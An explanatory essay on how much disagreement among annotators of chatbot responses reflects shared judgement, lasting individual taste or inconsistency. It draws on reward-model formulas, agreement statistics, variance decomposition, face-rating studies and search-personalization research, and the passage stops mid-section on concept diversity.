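# How Much Disagreement About What a Request Calls For Is Individual and How Much Is Shared

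## What it means for people to disagree about a request

People who judge how an AI chatbot should answer a request often disagree, and because developers train chatbots on these judgements, the disagreement affects how chatbots behave. For example, one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a widely used database program). One response described a robust and scalable server in the first person, while the other printed the prompt of a PostgreSQL terminal and waited for a command. A teacher planning a playful lesson on databases could well want the description, while a programmer practising queries needs the pretend terminal, and neither has misunderstood the request. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the example from a dataset in which annotators, people paid or recruited to judge AI responses, disagreed about it.

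That split is about request interpretation, which means judging what the person who made a request wanted and therefore which answer serves it. The words can be read in two ways, and nothing else in the prompt shows which one the person meant.

Other disagreements persist even when everyone reads the request the same way. For "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", the annotators disagreed about length rather than metal. One response discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 that it depends on the person's preference. A difference in stylistic taste is enough to produce that disagreement. Disagreements can also involve values. When the request was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected physical discipline and the other listed methods. An annotator needs a view about the treatment of animals to choose between them,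 and perhaps another about what a chatbot should help with.

Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. A user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of the integers modulo *n*, and one response suggested the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who does not check may still prefer that response. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read before they choose, found that they tend to skip the later part of responses, especially in the response they go on to reject. This is often sensible, since a bad answer can be obvious from its first lines, but annotators who do it miss any error or redeeming detail near the end.

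Knowing the cause of a disagreement is not enough to tell whether it would recur. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation and notes that ambiguity can interact with who the annotator is. A database engineer may read the PostgreSQL prompt as a request for a terminal every time, while someone with no leaning either way may choose the terminal one day and the description the next. The request is ambiguous in both cases, but only the engineer has a habit that a system could learn.

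The proportions matter for how to build an assistant. If most disagreement is personal and lasting, an assistant seems to need a model of each person it serves. If little of it is, a model of what people share seems mostly sufficient, and the remaining disagreement calls for clarifying questions or more careful annotators. Zhang and colleagues trace over 75% of the disagreements they examined to influences such as verbosity, complexity or unclear prompts. This rules out carelessness as the main explanation but leaves open how much of the rest is specific to particular people.

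### From a judgement to a reward model

To collect judgements, researchers start with a prompt and have one or more models write candidate responses. A prompt with two candidate responses, of which an annotator picks the better, is a preference pair. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined use different formats. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair and mark their favourite as slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators score each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and researchers subtract one score from the other to obtain a preference.

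*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used rankings instead. About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons, and for each prompt a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Ranking four responses yields six preference pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one person's reading of one prompt can supply many of the pairs used in training.

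From such pairs developers train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. They then train the chatbot to write responses that earn high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

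The formula has no term for who is judging. Suppose that three of four annotators always choose the PostgreSQL terminal and the fourth always chooses the description. The best-fitting lead for the terminal is then about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing it. The same lead would fit four annotators who have the same preferences but waver, each choosing the terminal three times out of four. A pooled model, which is trained on everybody's judgements without data on who made them, gives both cases the same scores.

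Developers often discard even the three-to-one split by training only on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority choices and on every individual judgement. With both methods, the models favoured one response about as decisively on pairs that had divided the annotators as on pairs that had not.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are less high than they look, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

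Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two annotators would reach if each kept their overall habits but chose without regard to the item. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Take two annotators who judge 100 preference pairs, each made up of a longer and a shorter response:

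| | No overall leaning | Both usually choose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the longer response | 35 | 65 |
| Both choose the shorter response | 35 | 5 |
| They differ (half each way) | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator picks the longer response 80 times in 100, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pairs, barely less than the observed 70%. Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the choices. Recording the same 100 choices as "left" and "right", with the longer response on a random side, lowers chance agreement to about 50% and raises kappa to about 0.40, because the annotators' shared preference for longer responses now counts as agreement rather than coincidence. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people have little in common.

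The same gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in real data. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts who labelled how chatbots respond to a user's disagreement reached 77.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.58. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement. It compared three language models acting as graders, and in one category their raw agreement was high but their kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same.

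For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset paper, reports that the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791. Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines, including on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt's instructions are unclear, and part came from removing data with more disagreement. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five, the vendor dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and a last filter removed responses whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. These steps removed about half of all annotations.

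Such filtering removes careless people, along with anyone whose tastes are steady but unusual, and the paper concedes that differences can stem from individual preference as well as misunderstanding. When Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement samples, they measured agreement of 0.389. They studied preferences between two responses rather than scores of single responses, so this number is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure, but published agreement clearly depends on which data were removed.

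Neither raw agreement nor kappa can distinguish two people with lasting differences from two people with the same taste who judge inconsistently. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for 75 comparisons and found that participants favoured the same response both times in 68.0% of them, which is lower than the agreement between InstructGPT's contractors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figure suggests that not every disagreement reflects a lasting difference between people.

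### Guessing for a stranger and judging for oneself

What annotators disagree about also depends on whose request they are judging. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. HelpSteer2's guidelines reserve the top helpfulness score for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". In both projects the annotators were third parties. If two of them disagree over the PostgreSQL prompt, they disagree about what someone else wanted, and each might be happy with either answer for their own use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges the risk that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

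Users who judge answers to their own prompts do not have to guess what was meant, so differences between them reflect what they want, together with any inconsistency in how each of them judges. But a prompt normally has only one owner, so these users judge different things, and their choices may differ because their prompts do. Disagreement is easier to count when many third-party annotators judge the same pair of answers, but it then reflects how they interpret the prompt, mixed with whatever personal taste they let in. Most datasets contain only one of these two kinds of judgment.

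A few studies collected both kinds of judgement on the same material. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations with chatbots and rated them. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders also gave ratings, with instructions to judge as if they were the user. One worker, who wrote of being excited about a move out west, talked it over with the chatbot and gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. Across the dataset, users liked conversations in which they felt that the chatbot matched their style, but the outsiders' ratings of that match were only weakly related to what the users liked. The outsiders also barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters, was below 0.25 on every question, so some of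 the difference between users and outsiders must be noise in the outsiders' ratings.

Reading emotions is a rougher analogy. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and asked outsiders to label the same posts. Kappa between the outsiders' majority label and the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Outsiders of the same age group, gender and race as the writer matched the writer's labels somewhat better. Requests should be easier to read than emotions because the writer is trying to get something from the reader, so these numbers probably overstate how hard it is for chatbots to read requests.

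The closest parallel to a request comes from web search. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had once typed into Google for their own purposes. In each experiment, the owner of a query and five randomly chosen assessors saw two sets of ten results side by side, with no sign of whose query it was, and picked the set they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query". The researchers had built one set to be better on average. In one experiment, both sets opened with Google's top result, but one continued with results 12 to 20 and the other with results 42 to 50. Owners favoured the better set more strongly than the other assessors did in all five experiments of this kind.

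"Better" here means better by Google's own ranking, an imperfect standard but the same one for both groups. The natural explanation is that owners knew what they had been looking for and strangers had to guess. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about quality among third-party annotators comes from missing information and would shrink if someone could ask the user.

How much this matters depends on what the judgements are for. Chouldechova and Mease cite earlier work by Voorhees, who compared judgements from people who had written the search topics with judgements from people who had not, and found that authorship made no substantial difference to which retrieval systems ranked higher. Both results can hold, because misreadings of single queries may cancel out over hundreds of queries and leave the ranking of two systems unchanged. The person who typed one of those queries still gets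 results chosen for somebody else's purpose.

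## How to separate shared judgement, individual judgement and inconsistency

Statisticians separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency by treating each rating as a sum of parts. Suppose annotators rate many responses on a scale from 0 to 100 and rate the same responses again a week later. Each rating is then:

rating = mean + item + rater's level + rater-by-item + occasion error

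The mean is the average of all the ratings. The item term is how far above or below that mean annotators as a whole rate a response. The rater's level is how generous or harsh one annotator is across all responses. The rater-by-item term is how much more or less she likes a response than the first three terms predict, and it recurs when she rates the response again. Occasion error is the part of a rating that does not recur, such as the effect of tiredness, a misclick or a passing mood.

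The database engineer always reads the PostgreSQL prompt as a request for a terminal. The mean rating is 60, and annotators in general rate the terminal response 10 points above that. She rates harshly, which subtracts 5 points, but she especially likes terminals, which adds 12. Today she is distracted and gives 3 points less than she normally would. Her rating is 60 + 10 − 5 + 12 − 3 = 74.

Variation in the item term is the shared component of people's judgements, variation in the rater-by-item term is the individual component, and variation in occasion error is inconsistency. Ambiguity has no separate term. It adds to the individual component when annotators read a request differently but each keeps the same reading, and to inconsistency when an annotator's reading changes between occasions.

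A rater's overall harshness or leniency affects her ratings but not which response she chooses. Suppose the engineer also rates the response that describes a server. Annotators in general put it 4 points below the mean of 60, her harshness takes off 5, her own taste takes off another 8, and random error adds 2, so she gives it 60 − 4 − 5 − 8 + 2 = 45. The terminal leads by 29 points. The mean and her harshness are in both ratings, so they cancel in the subtraction, leaving 14 points from the item terms, 20 from her taste and −5 from error. If she were twice as harsh, the lead would still be 29 and she would still pick the terminal. A preference for short answers does not cancel, because it raises her ratings of short responses and lowers her ratings of long ones, so it belongs to the rater-by-item term.

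### Why the same person has to answer twice

Variance measures how widely a term's values spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. If the terms are unrelated to one another, their variances add up. For example, if item variance is 40, rater-by-item variance is 20 and error variance is 30, the total is 90, leaving aside the rater's level.

When two people rate the same responses, their ratings share only the item term, so they correlate at 40/90 = 0.44. When one person rates the responses twice, her two sets of ratings share both the item term and her own taste, so they correlate at 60/90 = 0.67. A researcher can work backwards from the two correlations. The correlation between people gives the shared component, 44%, the gap between the two correlations gives the individual component, 22%, and the remaining 33% is inconsistency.

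If everyone rates each response only once, the second correlation is missing. The researcher can still find the 40 units of item variance but can't divide the other 50 between individual taste and error. Two people would correlate at 0.44 whether those 50 units were all taste or all error. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, a study of facial attractiveness, imagines judges who correlate at 0.40 with one another and also at 0.40 with themselves. Everything stable in these judges' ratings is shared, even though they correlate with one another at only 0.40.

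The time between the two occasions also matters. After a few minutes, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes inconsistency look like lasting taste. After a year, their tastes may have changed, which looks like inconsistency.

The same proportions hold for choices between two responses, though the agreement figures differ. Subtracting one rating from another doubles each of the three variances, to 80, 40 and 60, and leaves their shares unchanged. If the terms follow normal distributions, two sets of choices whose underlying differences correlate at ρ will match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. In the example, two people pick the same response 65% of the time, and one person repeats her own choice 73% of the time. A pooled model with a perfect estimate of the shared component would predict 73% of her choices, and a personal model that also had a perfect estimate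 of her taste would predict 80%. The personal model predicts her next choice better than her earlier answer does, because her earlier answer contains error.

These calculations are based on generalizability theory, which is used to estimate how far a result from particular raters on particular occasions carries over to others that would have served equally well. The average of ten annotators' ratings has a reliability of 40/(40 + 50/10) = 0.89 as a measure of the shared component. Averaging over people removes most of the error, but it also removes individual taste. A researcher who wants to measure individual taste has to average over occasions instead. The average of one person's ratings on ten occasions has a reliability of 60/(60 + 30/10) = 0.95 as a measure of that person's own opinion.

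An average over many judges can be highly reliable even when the judges agree little with one another. If 80 judges correlate with one another at only 0.10, their average has a reliability of 0.90. According to Hönekopp, researchers who studied faces had long overlooked this. They reported highly reliable averages and concluded that people largely agree about beauty. Developers could make the same mistake with a pooled reward model, because its scores may barely change with a new set of annotators even if any two of those annotators agree very little.

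### Choosing before or after meeting the user

The need for repetition is clearest when people choose between two responses. Suppose that in one population, 70% of people always pick response A and 30% always pick B, while in another, everyone picks A 70% of the time, at random. In both populations, two people agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so a single choice from each person can't distinguish the two populations.

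A system that must give everyone the same response should choose A in both populations, which satisfies 70% of requests. A personal model satisfies everyone in the first population by giving B to the people who want it. In the second population, there is nothing to learn about any individual, so a personal model still satisfies 70% of requests.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the difference as a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user then arrives at random, and the player scores if the user prefers the chosen response. In the changed version of the game, the player sees who the user is before picking. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers A, and let E stand for the average over users. The best possible scores in the two versions obey this inequality:

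E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

The left side is the score for choosing after learning who the user is, and the right side is the score for choosing before. The inequality means that knowing the user never lowers the score, but the size of the gain depends on the population. In the first population, z is 1 for some users and 0 for the rest, so the left side is 100% and the right side is 70%. In the second, z is 0.7 for everyone, so both sides are 70%.

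A third population shows that lasting differences are not enough by themselves. Half of its members pick A 90% of the time, and the other half pick either response at random.

| | 70% always A, 30% always B | Everyone picks A 70% of the time | Half pick A 90% of the time, half 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| One person agrees with herself | 100% | 58% | 66% |
| Best single response satisfies | 70% | 70% | 70% |
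| Best response for each person satisfies | 100% | 70% | 70% |

People in the right-hand column differ from one another. When choices are repeated, people agree with themselves more often than they agree with each other, and the gap is always twice the variance of z. But a personal model would be no better here, because A is at least as good as B for everyone. Personalisation helps only when some people's preferences fall on the opposite side of 50% from other people's. In this case, it would help only if there were a third response that the indifferent people liked more.

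Barreto and colleagues motivate their work with an audience in which 51% prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A system can give everyone the majority's choice and leave 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can mix the responses in proportion and leave everyone unhappy about half the time. This argument assumes that the 49% are the same people each time. If the split came from people who were nearly indifferent, no system could do much better than 51%, and the users it failed would hardly mind. The simulated users in the main experiments choose by fixed rules, so those experiments cannot show how much inconsistency would reduce the gain from personalisation.

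### How many people, and how many judgements from each

Barreto and colleagues also work out how the reliability of what a reward model learns depends on the number of annotators, m, and the number of judgements from each, n. They ask how far a model's average loss on the collected data can lie from its average loss over the whole population of users, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most:

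(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is how much the loss varies, on average, across judgements by the same annotator. B is how much the average loss varies between annotators, so a large B means the model serves some people much better than others. Collecting more judgements from each annotator reduces W's contribution, but only adding annotators reduces B's.

Some made-up values give a sense of scale. Let W be 0.04, B be 0.01 and δ be 5%, and suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgements:

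| Annotators | Judgements from each | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 annotators, even unlimited judgements from each would lower the limit only to 0.042. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest limit when as many annotators as possible make one judgement each.

That advice works for checking how well a given model serves a population, but not for measuring the individual component, because a dataset in which nobody judges twice cannot distinguish taste from inconsistency. It also doesn't help a developer learn what any particular annotator likes. Doing all three requires many people, several judgements from each and some repeated pairs, and the developer has to accept a looser limit.

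The same analysis includes an argument against personal models. If all users have the same preferences, a model that can treat them differently has no advantage over a pooled model, and may need more data to do as well because it is more flexible. Whether that flexibility is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the individual component, which has to be measured.

### Faces, films and prison sentences

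The most careful measurements come from outside AI. Hönekopp asked people to rate photographs of faces for attractiveness on a seven-point scale and to rate them all again a week later. In the first experiment about 30 judges rated 77 Caucasian faces. The second used 60 faces, a third of them Asian, a third Black and a third Caucasian, with 31 judges from the same three groups. In the third, 100 students rated 54 faces. Without the judges' general levels and some small shifts between sessions, his variance estimates divide up as follows:

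| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| Individual | 39% | 41% | 33% |
| Inconsistency | 21% | 27% | 25% |

Private taste, the individual component of judgement, was about as strong as shared taste. Judges' ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.43 with one another's and at 0.72 to 0.74 with their own repeat ratings. More than half of the variation that judges did not share was therefore lasting individual taste, which the correlations between judges alone could not distinguish from careless rating.

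He also considered whether a judge's level is part of taste. Some judges may give low ratings because they use the scale differently, and others because they find fewer faces attractive. In the third experiment, judges who gave lower ratings also tended to look at the faces for less time, which suggests that they did find them less attractive. Counting levels as taste raises the individual share of the stable variance from 44–56% to 57–65%. An annotator who gives every chatbot response a low rating may likewise be hard to please, but knowing this doesn't help a system choose between two responses for her.

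The range of faces changed the proportions far more than the choice of judges did. When Hönekopp kept only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, private taste accounted for 84% of the stable variance. When he kept the most and least attractive faces instead, it accounted for 35%. The variance from private taste hardly changed, at 0.64 in one set and 0.68 in the other. The shared variance rose from 0.13 to 1.26, because people agree more when faces differ greatly in average appeal. Preference pairs should behave the same way. Annotators who compare a good response with a broken one will seem to share a taste, while the same annotators may seem highly individual when both responses are good. A percentage from one dataset therefore doesn't show how much of people's disagreement is individual in general.

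How much of a judgement is shared depends on the question asked as well as the items judged. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found more shared than individual variance in simple judgements of what is directly visible, such as how masculine a face looks, and more individual than shared variance in complex judgements such as trustworthiness. Judging whether a response answers the prompt at all is probably closer to the first kind, and judging whether it is the most helpful response is probably closer to the second. A 2023 version of the paper also reported that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than ratings on a multi-point scale. That result would matter for preference pairs, which are also forced choices, but the abstract of the published version omits it.

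Netflix's film ratings provide a much larger test, but without the repetition. The company released them for a public contest to predict how users would rate films. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by some 480,000 users of some 18,000 films. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, split the variance of these ratings into parts. About a third came from biases, meaning that some films get higher ratings than others and some users give higher ratings than others. About a tenth came from personalisation, the part of a user's departures from those biases that the models could predict, and more than half remained unexplained.

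The data do not show that individual taste in films is minor. The biases combine the shared component with the users' levels, which don't affect a choice between two films. The unexplained part combines inconsistency with every taste that the models failed to capture, so the tenth is a lower bound on the individual component. Users also tend to watch films they expect to like, so many of their strongest dislikes are missing from the data. The contest did demonstrate a second way to detect lasting taste, even if a user never rates the same film twice. If a model that uses her past ratings predicts her new ones better than a model that doesn't, some of her taste must persist.

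Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein apply the same division to professional judgement in their book *Noise* (2021), where noise means unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Level noise is variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how individual judges respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation in the same judge from one time to another. In one study they discuss, 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases, and level noise and pattern noise were about equally large. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the pattern noise includes any occasion noise. Level noise seriously affects a defendant who draws a harsh judge, but it would have disappeared if the judges had only said which of two defendants deserved the longer sentence.

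Researchers now apply the model to AI systems that act as raters. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, on 13 measures such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from some models scoring higher overall than others. The other 32.2% was specific to a model and a transcript, and Boustanifar and Mansouri acknowledge that this part mixes noise with systematic differences in how a model reads a text. Excluding the differences in overall level, the shared part is 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2) = 52% of the variance, which matches the average rank correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. The shared part ranged from 74%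 for sentiment to 4% for a measure that involved counting specific terms and dividing by the length of the text. The models disagreed on that measure despite clear instructions because they counted both the terms and the words differently.

### The part of individual taste that follows groups

The individual component divides once more. Some of a person's departures from the shared view may be typical of people of her country, age or education, and the rest are hers alone:

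rater-by-item = group-by-item + remainder

Suppose that 5 of the 20 units of rater-by-item variance in the earlier example come from differences between groups. Ratings from two people in different groups still correlate at 40/90 = 0.44. Two people in the same group also share the 5 units, so their ratings correlate at 45/90 = 0.50. One person's repeated ratings still correlate at 0.67. The step from 0.44 to 0.50 is the group component, and the larger step from 0.50 to 0.67 is what a system using only a person's group would miss. Only the second step requires repeated ratings to measure, because the first compares different people, whose errors are unrelated. It is therefore much easier to show that groups differ than to show how much their members differ from one another.

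A real difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement between individuals. In Hönekopp's experiment with Asian, Black and Caucasian judges, faces received an average rating of 3.5 from judges of the same race and 3.3 from the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the variance due to private taste was no larger than in the experiment where all the judges and faces were Caucasian (0.68 against 0.69). In the third experiment, private taste made up 37% to 49% of the stable variance, depending on the sex of the judges and of the faces. Hönekopp attributed the variation in this share to chance.

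People may also share judgements within groups that a study doesn't record. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes an experiment by Bronstad and Russell, who found that family members and friends agree more about which faces are attractive than strangers do. Researchers who recorded only age, sex and country would count this agreement as individual taste. A small measured group component therefore rules out strong effects only for the groups that the study recorded.

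## People reading the same search query or the same word

A search query is a short request that many people type in the same words, so researchers can compare what different people mean by it. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate search results for queries such as "cancer", "bread recipes" and "toilet train dog". Participants either repeated a search they had made that day or picked a query from a list, preferably one that interested them. They rated at least 40 results, shown in random order, as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally would want. The study collected 699 sets of ratings for 119 queries, 17 of which had ratings from at least six people.

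Chouldechova and Mease's assessors had to guess what a stranger wanted, but these participants judged results for their own needs. Some meant different things by the same query. For "cancer", one participant wanted information about treatments and another wanted information about the star sign. But people who described their goals in nearly the same words also disagreed. Three participants wanted information about Microsoft, the company. Twenty-six of the 40 results were relevant to at least one of them, but all three gave the same rating to only one of those 26, Microsoft's home page.

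Teevan and colleagues think the descriptions were too vague to capture the differences. Someone who searches for "trailblazer" and explains that she means the Chevrolet car still hasn't said whether she wants prices or safety ratings. Some of the disagreement could also come from individuals rating inconsistently, which the study can't rule out because nobody rated the same results twice.

### The best ranking for one person and for a group

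To measure how well a ranking serves someone, the researchers used discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the value of the results and gives less weight to those further down:

score = G₁ + G₂/log 2 + G₃/log 3 + G₄/log 4 + …

G₁ is the value of the first result, G₂ of the second, and so on. A highly relevant result is worth 2, a relevant one 1 and an irrelevant one 0. With logarithms to base 2, the first two places count in full, the third counts 63% and the fourth 50%. For "slr digital camera", two participants, A and B, found these results useful:

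| Result | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page "DSLR" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| About.com page on professional cameras | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Canon's product page | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| About.com camera gallery | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wikipedia page on single-lens reflex cameras | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best ranking for B alone puts her three useful results first and scores 2 + 1 + 0.63 = 3.63. The best common ranking orders the results by their totals, as in the table. This puts Canon's page third and moves the gallery down to fourth, so B's score is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5, or 96% of her best. A's score is 97% of his best. Teevan and colleagues call the shortfall from 100% the potential for personalization.

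The shortfall is small even though A and B gave the same rating to only one of the five results. A list can include results for several readings of a query, and B loses little by skipping one link. A chatbot that gives a single answer usually has to base it on one reading, so the same amount of disagreement could lead to a larger shortfall for its users.

The gap grows as the group does, because every new member may want something different, but it grows more and more slowly. As a simple example, suppose that 70% of searchers want page A first and 30% want page B first. The best common ranking for a group puts the group's more popular page on top:

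| People in the group | Average share who get their page first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 71% |
| Very many | 70% |

Real curves have the same general shape. Teevan and colleagues drew two for groups of up to 23 people. In place of ratings, one curve used which results people clicked, and the other used how closely each result matched the documents and emails on a person's computer. Both curves flattened as the groups grew. The level where a curve flattens is the best a search engine can do without knowing who is searching.

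The curve does not separate differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. Researchers score each person's ideal ranking against the same single set of ratings they used to build it, so it always gets 100%. The table would look the same if every searcher wavered, wanting A 70% of the time. The potential for personalization is therefore an upper limit on what personalization could achieve.

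In a smaller 2007 study, *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, the same three researchers had fifteen participants rate the top 50 results for about ten queries each. For the five queries that at least six people had rated, the best common ranking scored 23% higher than the search engine's ranking, and the best personal rankings scored 38% higher. About three-fifths of the possible improvement was therefore available without knowing who was searching. The researchers expected the common ranking to do worse with a larger group, which would raise the personal share, but removing the inconsistency would lower it.

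They also built a system that tried to exploit the gap by favouring pages a person had visited before and results that resembled material on her computer. On a scale where 1 is a person's ideal ranking, the ordinary web ranking scored 0.57. Rankings that matched the query only against personal information scored at most 0.53, and the best combination of personal information and web ranking scored 0.59. The web ranking, which reflected what people had in common, was more useful than the system's information about each person, although it also drew on much richer data, such as the links between pages. The gain of 0.02 is best read as a lower limit, like the tenth of the variance that the Netflix models could personalise.

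### Which queries divide people

The potential gain varies greatly from query to query. Search engines can't ask people to rate 40 results for every query, so Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, looked for signs of disagreement in records of what people clicked. One such sign is click entropy:

H = −Σ p(r) log p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of clicks that go to result r. Entropy is zero if all the clicks go to one result, and it rises as they spread over more results. The researchers found that it reliably indicates when different people will find different results relevant. Average click position was another strong predictor of ambiguity, presumably because people who are content with the first result don't look further. *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* reports that the query's length, the number of alternative queries the search engine suggested,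 and whether the query contained part of a web address also helped predict ambiguity.

Clicks understate how much people differ because people tend to click results near the top, even when they would have preferred something further down. In the 2009 study, which included a week of clicks from about 1.5 million users, the gap based on clicks was smaller than the gap based on ratings.

Click entropy can also be high when nobody disagrees. *Query Ambiguity Revisited* (Wang and Agichtein, 2010) compares the queries "lyrics" and "people". Clicks are widely spread for both, with entropies of 2.26 and 1.73. Someone who types "lyrics" wants to explore song sites and may open several, while someone who types "people" wants the magazine, Yahoo's people search or a bank called People's United. Wang and Agichtein therefore calculated the entropy of each user's own clicks, which averaged 0.317 for "lyrics"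 and only 0.007 for "people". Most of the spread for "people" is between users, so personalisation might help there, but it would do little for "lyrics".

They tested whether the idea helped tell ambiguous queries from exploratory ones, using queries that members of their laboratory had labelled by hand. Adding measures based on each user's clicks raised the accuracy of one method from 66% to 72% and of another from 68% to 71%, but lowered that of a third from 68% to 65%. The measure also can't show that users stick to their readings, because anyone who clicks only once has an entropy of zero, whatever she would click next time.

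### Lasting readings and passing needs

One person may also mean different things by the same query on different days. Teevan and colleagues give the example of "SIGIR", which can stand for a group that runs a conference on information retrieval or for the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction. A search researcher probably means the conference every time, which is a lasting trait of hers. But what she wants to know about it depends on her situation, and she may want the submission deadline in January and the programme in July.

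In the statistical model, a rater's lasting tendencies and her needs at the moment are both part of how her judgement differs from everyone else's. Whether a study can distinguish them depends on when she repeats her ratings. In the earlier example, the item variance was 40, the rater-by-item variance 20 and the error variance 30. Suppose 12 of the 20 rater-by-item units are lasting and the other 8 depend on what she needs at the moment. If she rates the results twice in one afternoon, her needs are the same both times and her ratings correlate at 60/90 = 0.67. If she rates them again months later, with unrelated needs, they correlate at 52/90 = 0.58. Repeating the ratings too soon would therefore inflate the estimate of the lasting individual component from 12 units to 20.

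She knew what she wanted on both occasions, so the 8 units don't reflect carelessness, though they would look like inconsistency in the later comparison. A clarifying question or her previous query might reveal what she wanted each time, but a profile of her tastes wouldn't.

Teevan and colleagues' ratings can't separate traits from situations, because each person judged a query only once. Their system provides some indirect evidence of traits, since it could only have improved the rankings if people's past reading and browsing were related to what they wanted now. In addition, 170 Microsoft employees used the system for five weeks. They clicked in a special area above the ordinary results for 5.5% of queries when it contained personalised results and 4.3% when it contained ordinary ones. The rate reached 7.5% when more than 100 items in the person's history matched the query. The comparison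 isn't clean, because most queries with ordinary results were ones for which the system found too little in the person's history, and those queries may have differed in other ways.

### Different concepts behind the same word

People may also differ in what they understand by the words in a request. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied this with 1,799 online participants in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each participant received one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. They judged 36 such pairs, each twice, and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

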